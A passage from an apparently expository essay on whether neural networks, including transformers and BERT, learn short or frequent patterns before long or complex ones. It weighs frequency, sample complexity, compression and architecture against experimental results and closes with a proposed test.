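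The rewritten stories differ in quality as well as in interaction order. A line from the third-order version begins "He was very hungry lion the with not could play". The deeper models fit real text better, so their stories contain more of everything a transformer might learn late, including rare patterns. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling method could leave traces of the original text. The results are good evidence that transformers keep learning patterns that low-order models miss, but weaker evidence that the number of interacting tokens determines when a pattern is learned.

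### Are simple patterns just common?

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead simply favour patterns that are disproportionately frequent in the training data. Low-order patterns may be frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. Biderman and colleagues raise this possibility, without testing it experimentally, while discussing how the distributional bias might relate to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

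The link between shortness and frequency in n-grams is partly unavoidable. Every occurrence of "at the end of the day" contains "the day", so a phrase can never be more common than a shorter phrase inside it. A model that learned phrases purely in order of frequency would therefore usually learn the shorter one first. The successive n-gram peaks in language models are consistent with learning ordered by either complexity or frequency.

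However, frequency can't explain everything, because a model can need far more samples to learn one pattern than another that is equally common. Bardone and colleagues analysed artificial data in which every sample contains two patterns. The first is extra variance along one direction, which is a pairwise statistic. The second is an unusual distribution along another direction, where the variance is ordinary, so only higher-order statistics reveal it. In d dimensions, a simple denoiser can learn the first pattern from a number of samples roughly proportional to d, but needs at least on the order of d³ for the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 samples against a million when d is 100.

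The order of a statistic doesn't by itself determine how many samples a network needs to learn it, either. Bardone and colleagues prove that if the hidden variables behind the two patterns are correlated, the number of samples needed to learn the second also becomes roughly proportional to d. Learning the easy pattern then helps the network find the hard one, much as learning x₁ helps it find x₂ in the target x₁ + x₁x₂.

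Differences in frequency also seem too small to explain the delays between levels in the random hierarchy model. A 32-token sentence contains 16 pairs at the lowest level, eight at the next, and so on, so each rule appears half as often as a rule one level below. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, it would double with each level. Of the first three plateau checkpoints that Cagnetta and Acevedo reported, the second came about 11 times as late as the first, and the third about 4 times as late as the second. These checkpoints are points on the plateaus rather than exact learning times, but both ratios are much larger than two.

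The order could also depend on both frequency and simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a rule is worth having once it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose the rule for "Burkina Faso" takes 40 bits and the rule for "at the end of the day" takes 90. With the savings in the earlier example, the name's rule reaches that threshold after three occurrences and the phrase's rule after 14. At the frequencies given there, that takes about 1.5 million tokens for the name but only 140,000 for the phrase, so the more complex rule would come first because its phrase is much more common.

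Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly synthetic data selected features in the order this account predicts. But the account describes what happens with more data, and a training run can also take longer because gradient descent is slow to find a worthwhile rule.

How often a pattern appears depends on what counts as the same pattern. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) examines how networks learn addition in different number systems. Less complex functions and more frequent carries both made learning easier, but frequent carries helped less when the carried values varied.

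### When the meanings come apart

The clearest test of context length comes from Yüksel and colleagues, who set the influence of each group of positions independently of its distance. In one experiment, the farthest group, the tokens 13 and 14 places back, had the most influence, and the nearest eight tokens had the least. The transformer learned the farthest group first, and the stages were generally even easier to see than when the nearest group had the most influence.

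Every position was available for every prediction, so frequency can't explain this result. Influence on the target can explain it, although the farthest group's influence was also concentrated in the fewest positions. Distance adds little difficulty in this task because the useful positions are fixed. Useful positions vary in ordinary text, so a distant token may be harder to find there even when it is as informative as a nearby one.

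BERT provides an example from natural language. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* suppressed the model's attention between grammatically linked words and tested it on a hidden token in short passages of varying length. The early drop in the loss coincided with gains on long contexts. The model improved first on the longest passages, then on progressively shorter ones.

This is the reverse of the usual n-gram order, but the treatment may have caused the reversal. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty made nearby words harder to use. In normal BERT, the gains appeared at all lengths at about the same time. The saved checkpoints were too far apart at that point to show whether the gains came slightly earlier at one length, so the experiment can't establish that normal BERT learns short contexts first.

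A third case separates ambiguity from ease of learning. In the lookup task of Sahasrabudhe, each string has K possible answers and a selector picks one. Reversing the task makes it unambiguous, because each answer belongs to only one string and the model no longer needs the selector. One might expect the reversed task to be easier, but it took longer at every K tested:

| K | Steps with ambiguity and a selector | Steps for the unambiguous task |
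|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 2,650 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 5,400 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 9,500 |
| 36 | 7,600 | 13,050 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes the difference to the strings that examples in the selector task share, which let what the model learns from one example help with others. In the reversed task, the model has to memorise each pair separately. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the reversed task requires six output characters instead of four. Each figure also comes from only one seed. The direction of the difference is consistent, but its size is uncertain.

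Networks also don't always start with the most predictive information available. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image classifiers relied on a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the class better. "Frequency" here means how quickly brightness changes across an image. Since the low-frequency components were few and highly correlated with the class, each may have provided a stronger signal than any single high-frequency component.

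### What a plateau justifies saying

If a model's predictions match those of a limited predictor during a plateau, we can say that this model, on this data, learned the pattern that predictor uses before it learned the next one. That pattern need not be simpler in any absolute sense. How soon a model learns a pattern depends on how often the pattern appears, how much it improves predictions, and how easily the model can start to use it from its current weights. In ordinary text, short patterns are often frequent, useful for prediction, and easy to start using, which could be enough to produce the familiar order from short to long contexts.

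In Yüksel and colleagues' runs with three equally important patterns, chance decided which pattern the model learned first, so being learned first was not evidence that a pattern was simpler. Another run might have started with a different one. When the groups overlapped, models with three heads learned them in a different order from models with four, so the architecture can also affect the order.

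A direct test for language models would be to add made-up patterns to ordinary training text and vary their length and frequency independently. The last token of each long pattern would have to be unpredictable from any shorter part of it, and learning any pattern would have to reduce the loss by the same number of nats per occurrence. If the model learned common long patterns before rare short ones, frequency could outweigh length. Length would matter in its own right if the model learned short patterns first when the frequencies were equal.
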